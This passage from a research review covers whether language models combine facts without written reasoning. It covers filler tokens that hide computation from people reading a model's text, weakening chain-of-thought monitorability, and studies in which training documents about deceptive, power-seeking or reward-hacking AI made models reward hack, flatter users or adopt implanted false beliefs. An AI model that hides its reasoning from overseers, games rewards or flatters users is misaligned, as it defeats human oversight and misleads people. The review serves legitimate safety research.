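Longer questions also ask for the state's motto, flower or number of counties, or for the year or day of the month the award winner was born. One three-hop question adds Michael Faraday's age at death to 1900, then asks for the birth year of the Oscar Best Actor winner for a film released in the resulting year. Faraday died at 75, and Jack Nicholson, who was born in 1937, won for a 1975 film. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without writing any of the steps.

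Greenblatt guarded against lucky guesses and easy questions. For each type of question, always picking the most common answer would score below 5%, and the same is true of the intermediate values in a chain. He avoided phrases that are practically another name for something. For example, "the 17th US president" appears so often next to "Andrew Johnson" that asking for that president's birthday is closer to one hop than two. He also never used the same type of step twice in a question.

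He then checked whether missing facts caused the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. So when it has to answer immediately and gets a question wrong, a missing fact is almost never the reason. He checked only Opus 4.5, so some errors by older models such as GPT-4 may come from facts they didn't know.

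| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

(Filler is meaningless extra text after the question. The GPT-4 scores are from whichever version of the prompt worked best.)

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions, which is a bit surprising given the other scores. If Gemini 3 Pro recalled nearly every fact and correctly combined each fact with the next 60% of the time, it should get about 36% of three-hop questions right (0.6²), close to the 34% it scored, and about 22% of four-hop questions (0.6³). This calculation is rough because the mix of facts differs between question lengths, but the drop to near chance suggests a limit on how many steps fit into the network's layers.

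Models have improved a lot since 2024. The bridge in this test is often a number or a year, the kind that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled worst in the earlier test. But newer models aren't always better, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Scores also depend heavily on which facts are tested. On a second set of two-hop questions, about more familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because it knows award winners unusually well and the second set left them out.

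### Was Gemini reasoning where nobody could see it?

Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the beginning of each reply to get the model to answer straight away, and put 20 worked examples in the prompt. He marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it.

The model may still have sometimes reasoned in text that OpenRouter, the service Greenblatt used to access it, did not pass on. He puts the chance that this kind of problem greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%.

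There are good reasons to think Gemini didn't reason in hidden text. He limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit barely changed the results. Gemini was also near chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped it do much better. The unusual prompting could even have lowered its scores.

### Filler and repeated questions

Greenblatt's filler, a count from 1 to 300, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler for the Claude models.

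The count contains no information about the question, and because it is part of the prompt, the model still answers in a single forward pass. But the network computes internal states for every token in the prompt, including the numbers in the count, so it has 300 more token positions for computation before it answers. Filler doesn't add layers, though, so each step still has to happen in a higher layer than the one before it.

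So filler should help a model do more steps at the same time, but not many more in a row. Another of Greenblatt's experiments shows how much this difference matters. Some questions required adding two numerical facts that a model can look up independently. Others required naming the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds a lookup that can't start until the model has done the addition.

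| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 (question repeated) | Gemini 3 Pro (with filler) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Element whose atomic number is the sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Naming an element from its atomic number is very easy on its own, so the drop comes from having to do it as the last step. The small networks that Wang and colleagues trained also did better on comparisons, where both lookups can happen at once, than on chains.

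When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. The task then only requires matching text, much as in the tests by Detkov and colleagues.

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and posted two questions about it on the prediction market Manifold. The first was whether a model could, by 2026, add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right 128 times out of 128. The second was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini answered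 correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never did. Greenblatt concluded that Gao was wrong on both, though the second result depends on one model and some helpful prompting.

### Reading the computation over the filler

Filler is a concern for anyone who wants to oversee a model by reading its text, because readers can't see the computation behind a row of dots. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tried to recover that computation from the network's internal states.

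They used two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which let them inspect those states directly. One task had two hops, such as finding the capital of the Indian state of Haryana and then giving the last letter of its name. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on these questions from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Many place names share a last letter, so guessing succeeds more often here than in Greenblatt's test. On systems of equations, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

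Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help at all, as expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on a question it has already read. Another very large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained only four points from filler on the letter task and nothing on addition.

The researchers converted the models' internal state at each filler token into words and numbers to see what the models were doing. When DeepSeek had to add two facts, the first number was easiest to read near the start of the filler and the second further along. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, usually both numbers appeared but the sum did not, which means it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

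A number can be readable in the filler without the model using it, so Brauer and colleagues tested for use with pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts. They copied the internal states at the filler positions from the first question into the second and left everything else unchanged. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and it became the model's answer 13% of the time. This shows that the model uses what it computes over the filler, although it has other sources too.

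The researchers also compared filler with written reasoning on systems of equations. When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the values appeared through the layers in the same order as when the model answered without filler, but were spread over more tokens. This fairly directly supports the idea that filler adds room for computation without adding sequential steps.

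They also built an automatic method for recovering the intermediate values. It lists the 50 words or numbers that stand out most in the filler, and another language model picks the likely intermediate values from that list. Across both models and all four tasks, the method found the right values 82% to 94% of the time, without training or access to the correct answers. So someone with access to the network may be able to read computation that doesn't appear in the text. But these tasks make recovery easier, because each has a few definite intermediate values and the researchers knew what kind of thing to look for.

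A model can also produce its own filler. When the researchers gave Kimi K2.5 examples and told it not to reason in words, it wrote filler in 71% of attempts. On the equations in those attempts, it scored 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25.

### The trend since then

The Gemini and Claude models in Greenblatt's test are now about a year old. Research on later models has mostly measured general reasoning without written steps, using problems that don't require combining two stored facts.

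An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model has been through pretraining only, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of its average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Some changes to a network's architecture also helped. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with better unwritten reasoning.

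This makes sense because in pretraining a model has to predict each token in one forward pass, so anything it can work out within that pass lowers its loss. If the relationship holds, developers will keep improving unwritten reasoning without trying to, since pretraining aims to lower perplexity.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, has found a similar trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

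One of those properties is a model's need to write out its work. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, so they don't translate into a number of hops. A model also gets the details of a math problem from the prompt, but has to recall the facts in a two-hop question. Still, the jump is large enough that the best current models would probably beat Gemini 3 Pro's 60%.

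### Familiar facts and new ones

These scores don't measure how well the same models would combine two facts they had only just learned. Atomic numbers, Nobel laureates and US states appear in a huge number of pretraining documents, which often identify them indirectly. Many documents name an element right after its number, or a laureate right after the year. So when Gemini has to find element 86 without seeing "86" in the question, it has probably already had a lot of training in using facts of this kind as a second step.

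In the small network that Zhang and colleagues trained, a fact without such practice almost never worked as a second step, and Hay's birthplace had no such practice. So a model could score 60% on Greenblatt's questions and still be at chance on Russ and Hay.

Newer designs might change this. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, as draganover notes, and looping let small networks combine facts they had only seen separately. To test whether it does the same in a large commercial model, researchers would have to teach the model pairs of invented facts, with each fact in a separate document, and then have it answer questions that require both without reasoning in writing first.

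## Can a model act on a description of a chatbot without first repeating it?

A model that has learned where Hay was born only has to name a city, but one that has learned that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German has to answer an unrelated question in German.

The chatbot tests that Berglund and colleagues ran in 2023 are now dated. They used GPT-3 and Meta's first LLaMA models, and Evans, the paper's main writer, describes GPT-3 as much weaker than recent models at multi-hop reasoning. But researchers still use the design, and a follow-up study revealed a scoring problem that matters for any claim about silent reasoning.

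### Seven chatbots, described but never shown

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them, without any examples of their replies. In the usual test prompt, a chatbot such as Pangolin was given an input such as "What's the weather like?", and the prompt ended where the chatbot's reply would begin. They tested each chatbot on 100 inputs and averaged the results across all seven to get the overall score.

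At first, the training data contained one sentence per chatbot, repeated 300 times. The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in how they graded one of the tasks. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), and the score rose to 17%.

Adding three more chatbots with both descriptions and demonstrations raised the score further, to about 37%. These examples showed the model that a description predicts how a chatbot replies, but they didn't include any of the seven tested behaviors. Without the paraphrases, the demonstrations did not raise the score above the baseline.

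The average hides enormous differences between tasks. These are the scores with paraphrases and demonstrations:

| Chatbot | Described behavior | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | LLaMA (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 98% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 31% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
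| Narwhal | Labels a text as positive or negative | 10% | 35% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% | 0% |
| Pangolin | Replies in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's perfect score is not very informative, because the description contains the exact sentence the model has to produce. Without Quokka, GPT-3 averages 25%. GPT-3 scored 10% on Narwhal, but labeling each text "positive" or "negative" at random would be right about half the time, so GPT-3 was mostly not attempting the task.

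Models trained on the fact that Pangolin speaks German sometimes answered in German when prompted as Pangolin, but with the standard prompt the largest GPT-3 model never did. An English question probably makes an English reply the strong default, whereas a bare input like "Australia" doesn't suggest any particular reply for Aardvark's description to override. Later papers tend to summarize all these results as a clean success. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), for example, reports that a model trained on the fact about Pangolin answered in German when prompted as Pangolin.

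### Naming only the company

In the harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for instance as Latent's AI assistant, so the model had to combine information from two training documents. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had the best average, 9%.

Scores were near zero on almost every task. The exception was replying in German, which GPT-3 models had failed completely in the easier test. With one prompt, which put the user's question and the reply on separate labeled lines, they answered in German on most test inputs. Averages summarize results like this poorly, because a model that replied in German 63% of the time and always failed the other six tasks would also average 9%.

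Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German replies, but they don't explain why this task stood out. Two features of the setup probably helped:

- One of the demonstrated chatbots replied in French, and some of its demonstrations spelled out the link from its maker's name to the chatbot and from the chatbot to French. Pangolin needed the same chain with a different language at the end.
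- Replying in German takes fewer steps than some of the other tasks. To give a calling code, the model has to get from the company to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the task, and then recall the code for the country in question. For German, it has to get the first word or so right, after which the text itself calls for more German. The grading software accepted any German reply, whatever it said.

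It would also help to know how often the same models replied in German under that prompt when they were playing another company's assistant, because a general tendency to reply in German would be much less interesting than a link through Pangolin.

Even at face value, this is one success out of seven, and it depends on the wording of the prompt. The result is fairly consistent with Llama 3 8B's failure to combine two invented facts about Russ and Hay, especially since the models knew German well from pretraining.

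### Why recalling is easier than acting

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether models could state what they had learned. They asked the models what each chatbot's task was, using 50 prompts that were not in the training data, and searched the replies for the right keywords. With enough training data, even the smallest GPT-3 model did about as well as possible. The same model scored 10% when it had to behave like the chatbots.

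Unlike a question about the weather, a question about Pangolin's task directly prompts the model to recall the stored sentence. Acting on the description also requires the ability to do the task. Small models are worse at the task even when the description is in the prompt, so some of the gap between recalling and acting reflects a lack of skill. But lack of skill can't explain the whole gap, since models consistently did better with the description in the prompt than with the description only in their training data.

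Another of the paper's experiments also had clearer results for recalling a description than for acting on it. Two fictional news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot, and one outlet was more reliable. When that outlet was right 90% or 100% of the time, the model recalled the outlet's version of a new chatbot's task in nearly every case. Early attempts to have the model act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

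Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar failure in models that could state a person's college major but couldn't compare two majors without writing them down. Writing should help here too, because a model that writes "As a German-speaking model, I must respond in German" has turned a stored description into an instruction in its context.

Oddly, encouraging the models to reason in writing barely helped. With the prompt that encouraged it most, the largest GPT-3 model scored 42%, against 37% with the standard prompt. The next largest scored lower, 20% against 29%. One possible reason is that the models were already writing part of the step under the standard prompt.

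### Scoring the silent answers strictly

Berglund and colleagues could not block written reasoning because the models answered in free text. They chose a standard prompt that didn't invite it, read ten replies per task, and found none where the model recited the description first. However, their automatic grading gave credit for a calling code if the right number appeared anywhere in the reply.

Miles Turpin looked at this more closely in *Some quick follow up experiments to Taken out of context* (2023), using a newer version of the largest GPT-3 model. He distinguishes three kinds of reply from a chatbot that is supposed to give calling codes and receives the input "Australia":

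- **Obvious reasoning:** the model writes, as a thought, that this chatbot gives the calling code, and then answers +61.
- **Ambiguous:** the model replies "The calling code is +61".
- **Strictly silent:** the model replies "+61".

The original grading counted the ambiguous replies as silent successes, and Turpin found many of them. He argues that they are no different from obvious reasoning. Hundreds of training sentences had put the chatbot's name next to the words "calling code", so the model only has to recall those words. Once they are in the text, any model that knows the code can finish the sentence. The words supply the intermediate step, as "Hay" does in a written answer about Russ's spouse.

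When Turpin counted only strictly silent replies, accuracy halved, from 34% to 17%.

He then recovered most or all of the lost score. Starting the prompt with a few examples of chatbots giving bare answers worked best, bringing the strict score back to roughly the original 34%. He had also removed the written reasoning from the training demonstrations. Plausibly, then, the model could have answered silently all along and wrote the task's name because nothing steered it away from doing so.

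However, Turpin's sample prompt shows Raccoon answering "on" with "Off" and Quokka reciting its sentence, and both chatbots belong to the original seven. If they also counted toward the score, the prompt demonstrated two of the behaviors being tested. It showed only the format for the other chatbots.

Turpin's other results make it hard to treat any of these figures as a stable measure of ability. Changing the prompt format moved accuracy between 32% and 50%. He also had GPT-4 write more imaginative descriptions, including poems and mock reports. These raised the calling-code score by about 70 points and the German score from 0% to 20%, but did not help with several other tasks. On six tasks unlikely to appear in pretraining data, the model made real progress on two of the easiest, naming the month of a holiday and replying with a much larger number. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained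 to chat, scored only about 13% under strict scoring, partly because it tended to explain its answers.

The effect is smaller under the strict test than the original paper reported, but it is still there. Given a chatbot's name, a model can produce the behavior described for that chatbot without writing anything in between, at least when the behavior is familiar.

### Following instructions learned in training

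With the right training, newer models can also act on descriptions of unfamiliar procedures. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) replaced the chatbots with small invented computer programs. They first trained models on the code of 100 programs and examples of their outputs. They then trained the models on the code of 100 other programs, without examples, and asked what those programs would output, referring to each by name.

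Alibaba's Qwen3-14B was right 37% of the time. It did poorly or failed completely if the researchers left out either stage of training. Varied wording around the code was again essential. The models got some outputs right without writing out the calculation, but they did better when they wrote it out. They were also more reliable when the code was in the prompt.

Cook and colleagues ran a second test with no written reasoning in training or testing. They invented 200 grammars, each a set of rules for word order, and trained the model on example sentences for half of them and on only the rules for the other half. When prompted for a sentence in one of the rules-only grammars, the model started writing it immediately, and its sentences followed the rules far more often than random strings of words would. Each new word could depend on the words already written, but the rules never appeared in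 the text.

GPT-4o, unlike the smaller models, could do some silent chaining, running one program on the output of another when it had learned the two separately. GPT-4o's result is better than any obtained with Russ and Hay, perhaps because the middle item is an ordinary number, which appeared in many roles in training, rather than an invented person.

The kind of document also matters. *Exploring out of context reasoning (OOCR) fine tuning in LLMs* describes training five models on 417 generated documents about how tests of AI systems differ from real use. GPT-4o became significantly better at tasks where the way it replied had to show whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, but most of the other models did not. Training on real research papers about such tests had no effect or made performance slightly worse, possibly because the useful information was spread too thinly.

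### Recognizing a chatbot from its behavior

A model can also use a description in the opposite direction, to infer from behavior which chatbot it is. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross (which gives wrong yes-or-no answers) and a new one, Axolotl (which uses words that begin with vowels). They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were, for example, in German, and asked it what its name was and how it behaves.

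After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It had done so 49% of the time without seeing any replies, so the German replies explain only the increase. GPT-4o failed the test for the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's style of reply. GPT-4o mini showed no convincing sign of the ability for any of the three.

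This test let models write more than the strict version of the chatbot test did. The questions asked for the name and behavior together, so a model could write "I reply in German" and then work out the name from its own words. The questions put the name first, which makes this less likely, but models didn't have to answer in that order.

The training data also made the inference fairly short. Some of the questions asked which chatbot suits people who want replies in German, and the answer was Pangolin. The model had therefore been trained to go from German to Pangolin, so the reversal curse was no obstacle. It only had to recognize that the text in front of it was German.

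Imran and colleagues consider two explanations. The model might silently work out a description of the replies, then look up the matching name, which would be two-step reasoning. Or training might have tied the name and the description so closely that German text brings up both at once. They suggest that harder questions, such as which chatbot would *not* have written these replies, could distinguish between the explanations. A simple association shouldn't be enough to answer that.

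### Descriptions that make a behavior easier to train

A model that almost never acts on a description may still be affected by it when further training rewards the behavior. Berglund and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They fine-tuned one version on descriptions of ten chatbots and a control version on the same data without Pangolin's. Both then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training strengthens the ones that score well. The prompt, in English, asked Pangolin for a film review, and the reward for a reply y was:

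R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

Here sentiment(y) measures how positive the review is, from 0 to 1, and is_german(y) is 1 for a German reply and 0 otherwise. The prompt contained no hint of the bonus for German.

The control version learned to write glowing reviews but never found the bonus, and its average reward ended at about 0.95. The version trained on text about Pangolin was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. It only had to try German occasionally for training to reinforce it. The researchers had also removed written reasoning from the demonstrations in this experiment, so the model had no examples of stating its task before performing it.

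Imran and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, one that had already learned the chatbots' descriptions and one that was ordinary GPT-4o. Over seven rounds, they trained both on replies that never mentioned Axolotl and had a growing share of words beginning with vowels. The version that had learned the descriptions began 50% of its words with vowels after four rounds, while the ordinary version needed all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no difference. The comparison is less well controlled than the one with LLaMA, because the ordinary GPT-4o had no earlier fine-tuning, and learning the descriptions had also taught the other version to keep its replies short.

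The researchers also asked the model for its name after each round. It called itself Axolotl most often after the second round. It then mostly gave that answer less often, and by the sixth round the answer was less common than before the vowel training began, even though the model was by then writing much more like Axolotl.

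## Do documents about an AI's habits change answers given without reasoning?

Berglund and colleagues taught their chatbots' habits through one-sentence descriptions. Researchers have since moved to synthetic document fine-tuning, training a model on thousands of generated articles, stories and papers that all treat a chosen claim as true. The claim can be about the model itself. This training clearly changes what models do, but most tests let the model write before it acts, so the change may come through its written reasoning. The tests that require an immediate answer also find effects, from barely measurable to very large.

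### Statements that contradict the examples

In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) ran an early test of this kind by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on example chats and plain statements together. In the chats, the assistant refused to help with medical problems, such as an infected ear, but helped with broken objects, such as a chair. Every refusal began with "Sorry" and every helpful reply with "Sure". The statements, worded in many different ways, were about a few body parts and objects that did not appear in the chats. Some were instructions to answer questions about a certain body part, such as the hip.

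The chats suggest that the model should refuse a question about a hip, and the statements tell it to answer. Meinke and Evans measured how far the statements moved the model:

effect = ln[p₁(Sure) / p₁(Sorry)] − ln[p₀(Sure) / p₀(Sorry)]

Here p₁ is the probability from a model trained on both the chats and the statements, and p₀ the probability from a model trained on the chats alone. The sign was reversed where the statements called for a refusal. "Sure" or "Sorry" is the first word of the reply, so the model has no chance to reason in writing first.

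The average effect over 20 runs was 0.58, give or take 0.36, which multiplies the odds of "Sure" by about 1.8. The model trained on the chats alone typically gave "Sure" a probability of 1% for body parts, so the statements would raise that to just under 2%. Meinke and Evans estimate 3%, which seems too high for an effect of 0.58. Either way, the model would still refuse nearly every time.

The effect was often larger in a second test, about the gender of teachers. Models learned to write short profiles in which, for example, 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. Separate sentences stated that nearly all teachers in another country, such as Italy, were women. If a model would otherwise have made 20% of Italian teachers women, the largest GPT-3 model's effect of 0.52 would raise that share to about 30%, and Llama 2 7B's effect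 of 1.46 would raise it to about 52%.

A model could show this effect just because "Italy" and "female" kept appearing together in training. To check, Meinke and Evans changed the wording so that the key words no longer matched.

| Version of the test | Effect, largest GPT-3 | Effect, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Statements avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
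| Prompt names the capital instead of the country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Statements name only large cities, prompt names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The effect shrank but didn't disappear, so matching words can't explain all of it. The version with the capital is also a small two-hop test. To apply a statement about Italy to a teacher from Rome, the model has to connect a fact from pretraining (Rome is in Italy) with one from fine-tuning. In Llama 2 7B, the effect was about three quarters smaller when the model had to make that connection.

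Model size made surprisingly little difference. The effect in the original version was 0.31 for a GPT-3 model with 0.4 billion parameters and 0.52 for one with 175 billion.

Meinke and Evans leave open how the statements affect the model's answers. The model might recall a statement and apply it internally while answering. Or the reasoning might happen during fine-tuning, so that training on a sentence about Italy also changes what the model predicts for Rome, and the model needs no further inference when answering. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by inventing a city and teaching the model which country it is in only after the model has learned about that country's teachers. If the effect then carried over to the city, training on the statements could not have produced it in advance.

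### Thousands of documents and a one-letter answer

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), reports the largest effects on immediate answers. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. Some models got extra documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. Others got documents showing misaligned behavior, in which AI systems deceived people, sought power or otherwise acted against their developers' intentions.

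Each test question put the model in the AI's position and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Each prompt ended with an opening bracket, so the next token had to be the letter of the chosen action. The researchers averaged the results over several prompt formats and both orders of the options.

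The documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no documents written for them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
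| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Misaligned documents only at the very end | 74% | 68% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Aligned documents only at the very end | 1% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% means little on its own. Stronger evidence comes from the documents added in the last billion tokens of training, which changed the answers substantially in both directions, even on questions for which no documents had been written. The models chose these answers without writing anything first.

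However, these questions require much less combining of facts than the one about Russ's spouse. The prompt identifies the model as an AI, and thousands of documents describe what an AI does in much the same situation. Answering is therefore close to recall, at least for the questions with matching documents. The textbook questions match the documents less closely but cover similar themes. When Tice and colleagues instead used stories about good AI characters, mostly in everyday settings, the models improved far less. The researchers suggest the main reason may be that the original documents were more similar to the test.

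The documents might also make the model more likely to choose responsible-sounding options in general, even when the question isn't about an AI. Asking the same questions about a human employee would show whether the model had learned something specific to AI.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, trained a model about the size of o4-mini on documents from the same collection, then trained it to reason. This time, the model reasoned before every answer. On the questions from the earlier work, the documents still shifted answers in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents showed no consistent difference.

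The documents may have had less influence because the model reasoned in writing, or because it was a different model that had gone through a lot of later training on math and coding. To tell which, researchers would have to ask one document-trained model the same questions with its reasoning switched on and off.

### When the documents are about Claude

A 2025 Anthropic experiment comes closer to that comparison. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, reward hacks whenever it can in one set and never does in the other. Both sets discuss the behavior without including examples of it.

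The main tests gave the models chances to cheat in fairly ordinary ways. One asked for a very persuasive review of a phone, and a response counted as reward hacking if, for instance, it exaggerated the phone's features. The models had to reason on a scratchpad first and were told that nobody overseeing them would see it. The researchers then used other models to check the scratchpad for reasoning about how to maximize reward, and the response for reward hacking.

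| Model | Documents | Reward-seeking reasoning | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model | None | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Largest test model | Claude always reward hacks | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Largest test model | Claude never reward hacks | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | None | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku | Claude always reward hacks | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku | Claude never reward hacks | 0.3% | 2.9% |

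With the documents about a cheating Claude, reward-seeking reasoning rose by 6.8 percentage points in the largest model, and reward hacking rose by 4.4. In Haiku, the increases were 4.4 and 3.1 points. In both models, the increase in written reasoning is large enough to account for all of the new reward hacking if the two occur in the same responses, but the totals don't show whether they do. In a third model, reward-seeking reasoning increased but reward hacking didn't.

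The documents were also likely to encourage this pattern, because Hu and colleagues had added claims to the cheating set that linked thinking about reward with reward hacking. One such claim was that a model focused on maximizing reward will naturally end up exploiting it. A model trained on these documents has learned something about how a reward-hacking model thinks as well as what it does.

The documents about an honest Claude are harder to explain this way. Reward hacking fell in both models even though reward-seeking reasoning rose slightly. The models may have written more about what the user wanted, which the check for reward-seeking would have missed, or the documents may have changed the responses directly. Even before this training, the largest model reward hacked in 4.7% of cases and wrote reward-seeking reasoning in only 0.5%, so most of its reward hacking came without such reasoning.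 (The criteria were loose enough to count pretentious language in a description of a painting.)

In a test described in an appendix, the user gives some personal background, such as being a liberal politician, and asks a political question with two possible answers. The model has to answer immediately, without reasoning, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to the answer that fits the user's politics. This kind of flattery is a mild form of reward hacking, because people tend to reward answers they agree with.

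The results depended on what training came after the documents:

- After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of the answer, the cheating documents made flattery more likely.
- After Anthropic's standard reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, they still did. The honest documents made flattery less likely after every version of this training.
- After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, neither set had any effect.

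The documents changed some immediate answers, and the change persisted after one realistic kind of further training. The paper plots the sizes of these effects but doesn't give the numbers, and it describes the work as preliminary.

The results with a scratchpad were similar. The effect on flattery vanished after supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's production data but remained in some form after every other kind of training. Written reasoning may have preserved a little of the effect that immediate answers lost, but the researchers found no clear pattern in which effects survived.

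It's also unclear how many steps of inference led to the flattery. To infer the flattering answer, the model would have to connect itself with Claude, Claude with maximizing reward, reward with agreement, and the user's background with one of the two answers. Training could instead have made agreeable answers more likely without these steps, especially if some of the documents discussed flattery.

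Other evidence is mixed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on documents about a habit took up the habit but also reasoned about it at length. The later training that removed this reasoning also reinforced the habit directly. By contrast, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* cites 2024 work by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which models trained on synthetic documents strategically combined information from them and complied with harmful requests, even without a scratchpad.

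### False facts about cakes and gravity

Training on documents can also make a model use a false fact in tasks that never mention it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught Llama 3.3 70B one false fact at a time, using 40,000 documents for each. One fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the model tasks where the temperature mattered only indirectly:

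- write the code for a smart oven;
- describe the temperature safety rules in a commercial bakery;
- estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

The model usually relied on the false fact unless that fact was wildly implausible. Even a false law of gravity affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

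The model appears to combine facts over several steps, but it could write at length in nearly all of these tests. When it estimates a maintenance budget or writes code, it can state the oven temperature first and work from there, much as Llama 3 8B did with Hay's name.

In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues taught six false facts to Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, and told it to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps. The amount of thinking made almost no difference to how often its answers agreed with the false facts. Other ways of making it think longer had much the same result.

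The experiment tested whether a model would recognize a false belief as false if it thought for longer, and it mostly didn't. The questions were directly about the false fact, so the model needed only one stored fact to answer them. The results therefore don't show whether the model could have worked out the bakery's budget without writing anything. Asking for the budget as a single number, with and without reasoning, would be a much better test of that.

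The team also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the internal states of the document-trained Llama model. For all but the most implausible implanted facts, it mostly classified the false version as true and the real one as false. The documents had therefore changed how the network represented these statements before it wrote anything. But each statement was about the implanted fact itself, so this too is evidence of recall rather than combination.

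### A constant push

A described habit might not need to be looked up at all. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations* proposes that fine-tuning sometimes works by adding the same list of numbers to the network's internal state, whatever the prompt:

h′ = h + v

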